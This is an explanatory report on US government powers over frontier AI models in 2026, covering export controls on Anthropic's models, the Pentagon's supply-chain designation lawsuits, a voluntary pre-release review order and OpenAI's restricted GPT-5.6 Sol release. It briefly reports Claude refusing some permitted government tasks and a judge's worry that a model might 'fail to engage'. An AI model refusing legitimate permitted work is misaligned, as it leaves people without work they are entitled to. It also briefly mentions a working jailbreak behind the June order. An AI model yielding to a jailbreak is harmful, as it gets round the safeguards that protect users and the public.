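Three days earlier, Anthropic had published four papers on lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. The security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US cryptographic standards designed to withstand quantum computers, depends on certain lattice problems being hard to solve. An unreleased Claude model had found a quantum method that solves very large versions of some of these problems faster than earlier methods.

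A new panel of 21 researchers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, saw the results before publication. Its members called the attack "galactic", meaning that it has a theoretical advantage but needs far too much computation to be usable. Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the standards' lowest security levels. The panel found no new way for ordinary computers to break lattice-based encryption in wide use. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* adds that, at the sizes used in the standards, the method needs far more computing power than the best known attacks.

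The panel called this an initial assessment. Its members expected researchers to improve the method and left open whether it could eventually break the standards. No independent mathematician had yet checked the proofs. Anthropic had supplied versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, but only AI models had checked whether the Lean statements matched the papers' claims.

The members served in a personal capacity, though some had ties to the cryptocurrency industry, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026). One of them, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University, had also signed Stamos's letter in June.

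Cryptographers who agreed with Anthropic's conclusion still criticised the company. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reported that Nadim Kobeissi, who had received a draft, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" before publication and left "random folks like me" to reassure people.

The government's assurance may also have covered discoveries that the panel had not assessed. On 2 December the NSA and two other agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that they could not establish whether these were the findings in Anthropic's papers. The NSA referred to several companies, and its new guidance left the lattice standards unchanged. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said he had been briefed on "a big deal" that he could not yet describe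 in full. Asked what it affected, he told people to assume that it was anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two older cryptographic methods that protect much of the internet (Hindustan Times, *A quiet warning behind Big AI’s sudden rush to upgrade internet encryption*).

Experts quoted by the Associated Press, in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, said the announcements meant that organisations needed to replace current encryption faster, not that it was broken. Outsiders could read the evidence in the lattice papers, but they had only the word of the agencies and the companies for whatever Prince had heard. The official wording was also consistent with a threat that was real but slow, or that affected only a few systems.

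In an earlier case that went better, Anthropic reported in July that Mythos Preview had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme under government review. HAWK's designers later withdrew the scheme. In November Chris Peikert, a member of the review panel and chief scientific officer at the cryptocurrency company Algorand, cited the attack in an op-ed. He asked AI companies to give academic cryptographers access to their most capable models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, according to The Block.

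## The legal powers a government can use against a model

No US federal law gives officials a general power to block a frontier model because they think it is unsafe, and the executive order of 2 June 2026 set up only voluntary testing. A president can tell federal agencies to stop using a product, but officials need a statute to give a private company a binding order. In 2026 the Trump administration therefore used, or threatened to use, laws that Congress had written for other purposes, such as controlling exports and keeping saboteurs out of military supply chains.

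### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Whether a company needs a licence depends on three questions.

1. Do the regulations cover the item? They cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use something.
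2. Does the transaction count as an export? Sending an item abroad does. Under the deemed-export rule, so does releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. A company that shows controlled chip designs to a Canadian engineer in California has legally exported them to Canada. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons.
3. Does this export need a licence? The answer usually depends on a public list of items and on the destination, unless Commerce has sent the company an is-informed letter.

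Someone who wilfully exports without a required licence faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

Commerce had previously used is-informed letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security notes that such letters often come before public restrictions on particular foreign buyers, and calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

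Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Under that section, agencies must first identify the technology through a process that considers whether foreign countries are also developing it and whether a control would work. The security researchers who protested in June disputed both points. If Commerce skipped the process, this ground is weak.

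The other ground was a regulation on items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for that worry. But a risk from Chinese military intelligence does not obviously justify cutting off a hospital in Norway, and the firm knew of no precedent for using the regulation to restrict every foreign person in the world.

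### Weights, outputs or access

Rozenshtein identified three things the government might have been trying to control: the model's weights, its dangerous outputs, or any foreign use of it.

Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's own foreign employees, including some of the researchers it needed to repair the safeguards. Officials were also not enforcing the public list's control on weights. The Biden administration had added it in January 2025 through its AI Diffusion Rule, but four months later the Trump administration announced that it was abandoning the rule.

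The outputs reading relies on the definition of technology. If a model's answer contains information that someone needs to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer may be controlled technology, and the company plainly releases it to the user. However, Lutnick's letter named the two models and did not specify any kind of answer or the controlled items that the answers would help to build. Most answers have nothing to do with hacking. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which was the point in dispute.

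The access reading matches what Lutnick ordered, but it has the weakest support in existing law. A foreign customer sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In 2016 it added that potential access to technology is not a release, because such access does not reveal the technology.

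Commerce's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Commerce could say that distillation is a more serious threat, and Anthropic itself has complained about it. But distillation reproduces some of a model's abilities without revealing its weights, so it is hard to describe as a release of the model.

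The same essay suggests that Anthropic could have relied on an exception for software that is already widely available. That argument looks weaker, because Anthropic sold access to Fable 5 but never published the software.

Sanctions law would not have been a safer choice either. The Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, but the statute that authorizes them bars the president from restricting "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

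Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes legal software and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. It argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act and sanctions law, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, which gave Legion most of what it was asking for.

Legion had the better case about what counts as an export, judging by the published arguments. Its chance of winning is harder to judge, because courts often defer to the executive on national security and the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their statutory powers.

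### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the order, on 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would extend export controls to remote use. Its supporters were mainly worried that Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could rent time on them in data centres elsewhere.

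Mike Lawler, the bill's sponsor, told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items" (*Remote Access Security Act*, Congressional Record, 2026). His bill would let the Commerce Department require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network, if the secretary first determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Another supporter gave the example of foreigners using tools designed for offensive cyber operations, which is closer to the case of Mythos 5.

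The bill would be largely unnecessary if Commerce already had this power. The department's export-control bureau, BIS, had lobbied for the bill, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bill is therefore good evidence of how legislators and officials understood the law before June.

The bill does not settle what existing law means, because Congress sometimes passes a bill only to remove doubt. One supporter, Gabe Amo, said only that existing laws did not "explicitly" cover remote access. Judges also tend to give little weight to a later Congress's view of what an earlier one meant. By 17 November the Senate had still not passed the bill, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

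That month BIS went ahead without it. Under its new rule, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a foreign data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. WilmerHale doubts that the 2018 Act authorises all of the rule. But the rule concerns hardware that crosses a border, so a court could uphold it and still decide that an answer from a hosted model is not an export. The rule also gives BIS another is-informed power to require licences for specified items one company at a time.

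### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The administration's other fight with Anthropic was over how the military could use Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The account that follows comes mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

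Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. It also said Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to giving a supplier a veto over military decisions. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to do so.

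Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump publicly ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. On 3 March he made a formal determination, and the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

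### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth used two procurement statutes, and Anthropic sued over each in a different court on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocks the government's measures for the time being | 8 April: leaves the designation in force |
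| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Position in late November | Permanently blocked | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

In California, the government gave up most of its technical case. It dropped its claim that Anthropic could access Claude through a back door after the military had installed it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, because the company had been hostile in the press and had criticised the Pentagon's views on AI.

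Judge Rita Lin did not accept that officials feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security. Immediately after it, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract with the company and told it "we are very close here". Although the Pentagon could choose another supplier, she ruled that the measures were retaliation for protected speech. She also ruled that Anthropic had not had a fair chance to respond beforehand and did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk.

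The majority in Washington relied on a broader definition in the 2018 procurement statute, which covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, even without bad intent. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". In Baier's terms, he was asking whether the Pentagon could rely on the product, and it might not be able to even if it trusted the company completely.

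The rulings seem to conflict on whether Anthropic could enforce its restrictions. Lin found that they were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them, while Katsas held that it could enforce them through training. Both can be right, since Anthropic cannot change a copy of Claude that the military already runs, but it does train the next version. The majority had weaker evidence that such training had caused problems. It cited tasks that Claude had refused, but Lin found that in the main example, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

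In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the defense secretary's terms or risk being treated as a national security threat. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government, had argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the military to buy from another supplier, but it is less clearly a reason to stop contractors from using Claude in their own work for the Pentagon.

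On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reported that seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision before completing the review the law requires. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Such requests seldom succeed, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought this one probably would, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided by 20 November.

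### Was the June order retaliation?

The charge is more plausible because Judge Lin found in August that the same administration had punished Anthropic for its opinions less than four months before the export order. But she was ruling on the measures of February and March, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the appeals court saw "no causal connection" between Anthropic's speech and the designation it reviewed. The evidence of an earlier reprisal is therefore disputed.

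The government replies that the June order was about a working jailbreak and had nothing to do with the Pentagon. Lin tested the government's stated fear of sabotage by comparing it with what officials did, and the same test gives a more mixed result for June. Officials had Amazon's report before they acted, and Lutnick restored access after Anthropic changed its safeguards and promised closer cooperation. Two weeks after the order, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its new model. These actions fit a real security concern. The order's breadth fits less well, as does the decision to bind only Anthropic when, according to the company, other developers' models could do the same tasks.

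In a retaliation case, the company must first show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action. The government can still win by showing that it would have done the same anyway. Amazon's report gives the government a much better defense of its June action than it had for its March action. The earlier dispute may have made officials quicker to disbelieve Anthropic, but the public evidence does not show that they issued the order to punish the company.

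### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise contracts that he considers necessary for national defence. Officials would therefore use it to obtain a model, not to keep one off the market. Hegseth's threat went further than demanding priority for the Pentagon, because he wanted Claude on terms that Anthropic did not offer to anyone. It is unclear whether the Act lets the government demand such terms or make a company retrain a model to remove its refusals. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court had to decide.

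### The First Amendment objection

Some critics object to restrictions on models even without any sign of retaliation. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, told The National that people who develop and use AI keep their constitutional rights, including the right to share and receive information. The June order affected those rights for Americans too, because they also lost access to the models.

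The government can reply that it was restricting what a tool does, not what anyone says with it. That reply is fairly strong for a model that writes working attack code, but much weaker for one that summarises contracts for a law firm. A restriction on particular hacking tasks would therefore be easier to defend in court than a ban on all foreign use.

### Evidence, review and speed

The powers differ in how much officials must establish before acting, but all can take effect before a judge reviews the evidence.

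| Power | What officials must find | Who reviews it | How fast it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is-informed letter | A risk named in the regulations, such as diversion to foreign military intelligence; they need not publish evidence | The Commerce Department, then federal courts on limited grounds | On receipt |
| Section 3252 | A risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system | Federal district courts | Immediately |
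| Supply Chain Security Act | A significant risk, a need to exclude the product, and no milder measure reasonably available | The federal appeals court in Washington | Immediately if the matter is urgent; otherwise after the company has had a chance to respond |
| Defense Production Act | A need for the contract in order to promote national defence | Federal courts | Once the government issues an order |

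Anthropic switched off its models less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived. Its lawsuits over the Pentagon's measures took 171 days to reach a final ruling in California and 200 days in Washington, though Lin temporarily blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. At that pace, a company that sued on the day of the June order would have won an injunction on 29 June, one day before Lutnick lifted the controls.

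## Voluntary agreements and government requests

The US government got much of what it wanted from AI developers in 2026 through requests. A developer's consent is voluntary if the company could refuse without officials punishing it. Outsiders find this hard to judge because officials can apply informal pressure through requests, warnings or implied threats without issuing a binding order, and a company that gives in may prefer to call itself a willing partner.

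### The executive order of 2 June

In the White House order of 2 June, Trump gave several agencies 60 days to build the classified benchmark that determines which models count as covered frontier models. In the same 60 days, they had to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a company could:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
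- work with the government to choose those partners.

In the order's official text, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, who would get the model before the public. Many news reports instead described the period as a review before public release. The order does not limit how long the partner stage lasts, so a developer that followed every step could wait longer than 30 days to sell its model to everyone.

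Trump also included a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. This gives developers limited protection, because the clause restricts officials only when they act under that part of the order, and another clause preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Commerce Secretary Lutnick could therefore impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later without violating the order. Even if he had violated it, Anthropic could not have sued on that basis, because the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

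### How 90 days became 30

White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans in late April, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block them. Others may have wanted mandatory review, since Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports of an early draft that would have required it.

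By May the draft was voluntary and gave the government 90 days. Trump had invited technology executives to watch him sign it on 21 May. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that Elon Musk, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks each phoned Trump the night before or that morning. They argued that even a voluntary 90-day period would slow American companies in competing with China. Trump cancelled the signing a few hours before the ceremony.

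The final 30-day period was a compromise between the security officials, who wanted 90 days, and companies that had lobbied for about two weeks. An Axios source credited Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, with the shorter period and the clause against licensing.

Musk and Zuckerberg both ran companies that the review might cover, so they had an interest in weakening it, but their objection was reasonable. Leading developers were releasing a new frontier model about every 49 days, so a 90-day review would often have ended after the next model was ready. The industry was divided. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had broadly supported the earlier version, and Anthropic welcomed the final order, according to The Indian Express' *Why US President Donald Trump has issued order seeking oversight*.

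Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because developers could fit the review into their other release preparations. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes him as saying that participants in the discussions had agreed to cover only models with "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and not incremental versions of existing models. The order does not include that limit, so developers had to rely on Sacks's statement.

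### Gold Eagle

The order also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. The White House launched it on 14 July, 12 days late, under the name Gold Eagle. AI models were finding flaws faster than people could repair them, and several teams might be scanning the same code without knowing it. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) cites a senior official who said that government and industry engineers would check reported flaws, decide which were most urgent and fix them.

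Gold Eagle cannot order a company to repair anything. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* describes participation as voluntary, with no duty to report flaws. The White House did not name the participating companies. It also did not specify which agency would run the clearinghouse day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

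Companies need to know both before they can decide whether to trust the clearinghouse. A central list of unrepaired flaws would be very valuable to an attacker. Trump also told the Treasury to consult the NSA when setting up the clearinghouse, and the NSA both repairs software flaws and uses them for spying. A company might reasonably want the government to promise in writing not to exploit any flaw the company reports. At the time of the launch, the main legal protections for companies that share such information were due to expire on 30 September.

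### The limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

In late June, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol. The request came out of talks with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to reporting by The Information, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. After OpenAI told senior officials about its plans for a limited release, Lutnick phoned its chief executive, Sam Altman, and warned him not to go ahead until more agencies had agreed.

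*White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026) cites a source who said that OpenAI and the administration both considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June, reportedly to about 20 customers, whom it did not name.

It is unclear how much control officials had over the list. In a memo to staff, Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions only partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), the company said it supplied names and the government gave feedback. These descriptions differ in substance only if OpenAI could have added a customer that officials objected to.

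OpenAI objected publicly to the arrangement on the day it began. It did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", because the process would keep the best tools from defenders, businesses and partners abroad. It agreed because it thought this was the best way to reach a general release within weeks. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that Altman had no complaint about extensive safety testing but wrote on X, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers."

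CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. The wider release followed in July. Quartz (2026) judged that the restricted release had gone beyond the June order. The order allowed officials to help choose early partners, but only through a voluntary framework that did not yet exist. It gave them no say over when a company could sell to everyone else.

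Sacks's assurance about incremental versions did not exempt a model numbered 5.6. However, OpenAI described the model as a "step change in capabilities", so its number is a poor guide to whether it was incremental.

### The dispute over who chooses the users

On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House was taking over decisions about access to new frontier models. ChinaTechNews republished the story as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the members of Glasswing and Daybreak. One source told CNBC that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner for future releases. A person familiar with the matter also told CNBC that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of these approvals.

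A White House official denied that the government approves releases. The official told CNBC that meetings and tests were voluntary and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

The claim about Gold Eagle is the weakest part of CNBC's account. Under the June order, the clearinghouse deals with software flaws, and the separate framework for frontier models covers the choice of trusted partners. The source may have confused the two, or the White House may have planned to use Gold Eagle for more than the order describes.

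The claim about partners is more believable because Altman had described customer-by-customer approval three weeks earlier. The White House's denial can still be literally true if companies submit their lists and drop the names officials dislike, because then no official formally approves anything.

Officials completed the framework in August. The companies at a White House meeting about it on 4 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the government would keep the models in high-security environments and log who used them. Officials from several offices would take part in each review. This spreads the power to object, but it still leaves a developer unsure whose agreement it needs, as OpenAI was when Lutnick phoned.

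Companies that wanted to become trusted partners knew even less. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as one of the most sought-after tickets in corporate America. The administration had not published the list of partners, so a bank that failed to get access could not compare itself with those that got it.

### Where the law separates persuasion from coercion

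American officials may try to persuade a company, but the First Amendment forbids them to suppress speech with threats. Three Supreme Court cases show how courts tell the difference.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but it thanked the distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then visited to ask how they had responded. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The US Supreme Court ruled that this was unconstitutional censorship, because people do not lightly ignore an official's thinly veiled threat of prosecution.

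In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who regulated insurance in New York, had offered to be lenient with Lloyd's over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to continue. It asked whether a reasonable person would see Vullo's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Relevant evidence includes the official's wording and tone, her power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences.

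*Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) shows how hard it is for third parties to sue. Two states and five social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pressured platforms into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Court ruled six to three that they lacked standing, without deciding whether officials had coerced anyone. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before the alleged pressure. The plaintiffs could not show that officials had caused particular removals or were likely to cause more.

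The table applies the evidence that mattered in *Vullo* to the GPT-5.6 request.

| Evidence | For coercion | For persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to proceed without more agencies' agreement | The White House offices made a request |
| Power over the company | Lutnick could impose a licence requirement by letter, and had just done so to Anthropic | The two White House offices had no such power themselves |
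| The company's view | Altman told staff that the government was approving customers | OpenAI presented its decision as voluntary |
| Consequences | Anthropic's models had been offline for almost two weeks | Press accounts do not report an explicit threat |

The timing is the best evidence of coercion. In *Bantam Books*, the distributors could only guess whether a prosecution would follow, whereas OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department shut down its main rival's best models. But OpenAI would also have to show that officials wanted to suppress speech. The officials would reply that they wanted to keep a hacking tool away from attackers. No court has settled how far the First Amendment protects the release of a model.

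A customer that lost access would find it easier than the users in *Murthy* to prove what caused the restriction, because OpenAI announced that it was limiting the release at the government's request. However, the wider release in July left little for a court to remedy.

### Was OpenAI's consent voluntary?

A company can give in to pressure without anyone threatening it. Suppose a limited preview would cost OpenAI $50 million in lost sales and an order like the one against Anthropic would cost it $200 million. OpenAI would then do better to agree if it thought refusing carried more than a 25% chance of an order. These numbers are illustrative. After 12 June, OpenAI could have considered an order likely without any official mentioning one.

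Several critics concluded that the system was not voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called it "de facto licensing". Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, told Fortune that there had been an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned before the request that the government could use the choice of trusted partners against companies in conflict with it.

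There is also good evidence that OpenAI's cooperation was real. In May, before officials had restricted any model, OpenAI favoured working more closely with the government. It acknowledged that its tests could not capture every way Sol could be misused, and it planned two more weeks of human testing in any case. It also had a commercial reason to cooperate, since a good relationship with officials might help it avoid Anthropic's troubles and give it a part in writing the framework.

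OpenAI probably agreed to the testing willingly but to the approval of customers under pressure, which would explain why Altman defended the testing and criticised the approvals. OpenAI's participation therefore does not prove that developers trust the government.

A request is harder for a company or its customers to challenge in court than an order. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had a date and a stated legal basis, so a customer could challenge it. A phone call to Altman leaves much less to challenge, and the public may never learn what an official asked for. However, requests are quicker to withdraw and let a developer negotiate. OpenAI kept its model available to some customers throughout, while Anthropic had to switch off both of its models.

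Some critics objected to the method, not to the restriction itself. Brad Carson, who heads Public First, a political group that campaigns on AI safety, told CNN that the government may properly recall a dangerous model but must do so transparently and with "basic fairness". Sacks had defended the action against Anthropic on 13 June, but he objected to the policy after the GPT-5.6 request, warning in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that the administration would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

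### Access for allies and foreign companies

Before June, Anthropic had offered Mythos Preview to many foreign organisations, reportedly including NATO, but had cut off access for one telecoms firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

The order of 12 June made no exception for allies, so it applied equally to a security team at a British hospital and a Russian intelligence officer. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the order also covered foreign employees of American companies and people who defend computer systems in partner countries.

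Access returned unevenly. Only American organisations regained Mythos 5 on 26 June. Allies could use Fable 5 again from 1 July, but its safeguards block some defensive work, and many allies still lacked the less restricted Mythos 5. On 2 July, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models.

Lutnick had lifted the export controls two days earlier, so they no longer prevented Anthropic from giving Mythos 5 to an allied government. Anthropic was coordinating with US officials on giving it to a broader group. If allies were still waiting, the likely reasons were informal pressure, Anthropic's own caution or both.

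Officials had some grounds for moving slowly. Each additional user is another place from which access can leak, and the government wanted to secure its own systems before such models spread. But an American bank may depend on software that a European company maintains, and the bank stays exposed if that company cannot find the flaws in that software. A rule based on nationality is a poor way to distinguish such a company from an attacker. Vetting each organisation can do this better, although it is slower.

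The August framework left it unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that the June measures were moving decisions about access out of open politics. This means an ally has to negotiate with Washington for a product it could previously just buy from a company.

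Foreign leaders responded by talking more about "tech sovereignty", meaning less dependence on American suppliers. Axios reported that the idea was prominent at the G7 summit in France in mid-June, although the leaders also knew that they could not rely on homegrown AI alone. CEPA, a Washington think tank, describes one aim of Trump's policy as making American technology indispensable. The restrictions undercut that aim, because a foreign buyer that may lose access to a model overnight has reason to keep an alternative ready.

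On 17 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. Sacks called it "concerning" and wrote that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules if we bog ourselves down".

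## How a president changes frontier AI policy

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, so a president can change US policy on them quickly and a successor can change it back. Presidents do this mainly by issuing or revoking orders to federal agencies, choosing which official is in charge of AI, bargaining directly with AI companies' chief executives, and publicly telling agencies and companies what to expect. It is often hard to tell how much a president's act mattered, because companies and agencies had their own reasons to do the same thing.

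### Biden's bargain with the companies

In July 2023 President Joe Biden announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Nine more joined later. The companies promised to test their systems internally and externally for security, share information and develop ways to detect AI-generated content. A year later, MIT Technology Review found progress on testing, cybersecurity and watermarks, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. The companies had done less to report publicly what their systems could do and to give outsiders a way to report problems, the promises that would have most helped outsiders check the companies' claims.

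The companies would probably have done much of the testing anyway, since they were selling models to businesses that cared about security. FedScoop also doubts that the pledge was their only reason for testing. Google and Salesforce later published updates on their progress, so Biden may have had more effect on what the companies disclosed.

When Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment.

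### Executive Order 14110 and its revocation

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. In its opening, he wrote that AI held potential for "both promise and peril". The dangers he listed were fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security.

The order also required developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government about the training and share the results of their safety tests. Biden imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry. A company could work out for itself whether its model was over the threshold, which it cannot do with the classified benchmark of 2026.

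Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished its proposed rule for regular reporting. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes Biden's AI policies as "overreaching and harmful". The revocation ended the legal duty but not the government's testing, because Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to the testing separately in August 2024.

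Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, had told FedScoop that companies would face less federal pressure under Trump and that safety would become a lower priority. That prediction fits 2025 better than 2026. Less than 17 months after the revocation, Trump's officials forced two models off the market, which Biden's officials never did.

If Trump had kept the order, Anthropic might have had to report its test results for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But Amodei went to Washington and told officials about the model anyway, so the government lost little in that case. The reporting requirement would matter more for a developer that preferred not to tell the government about its model.

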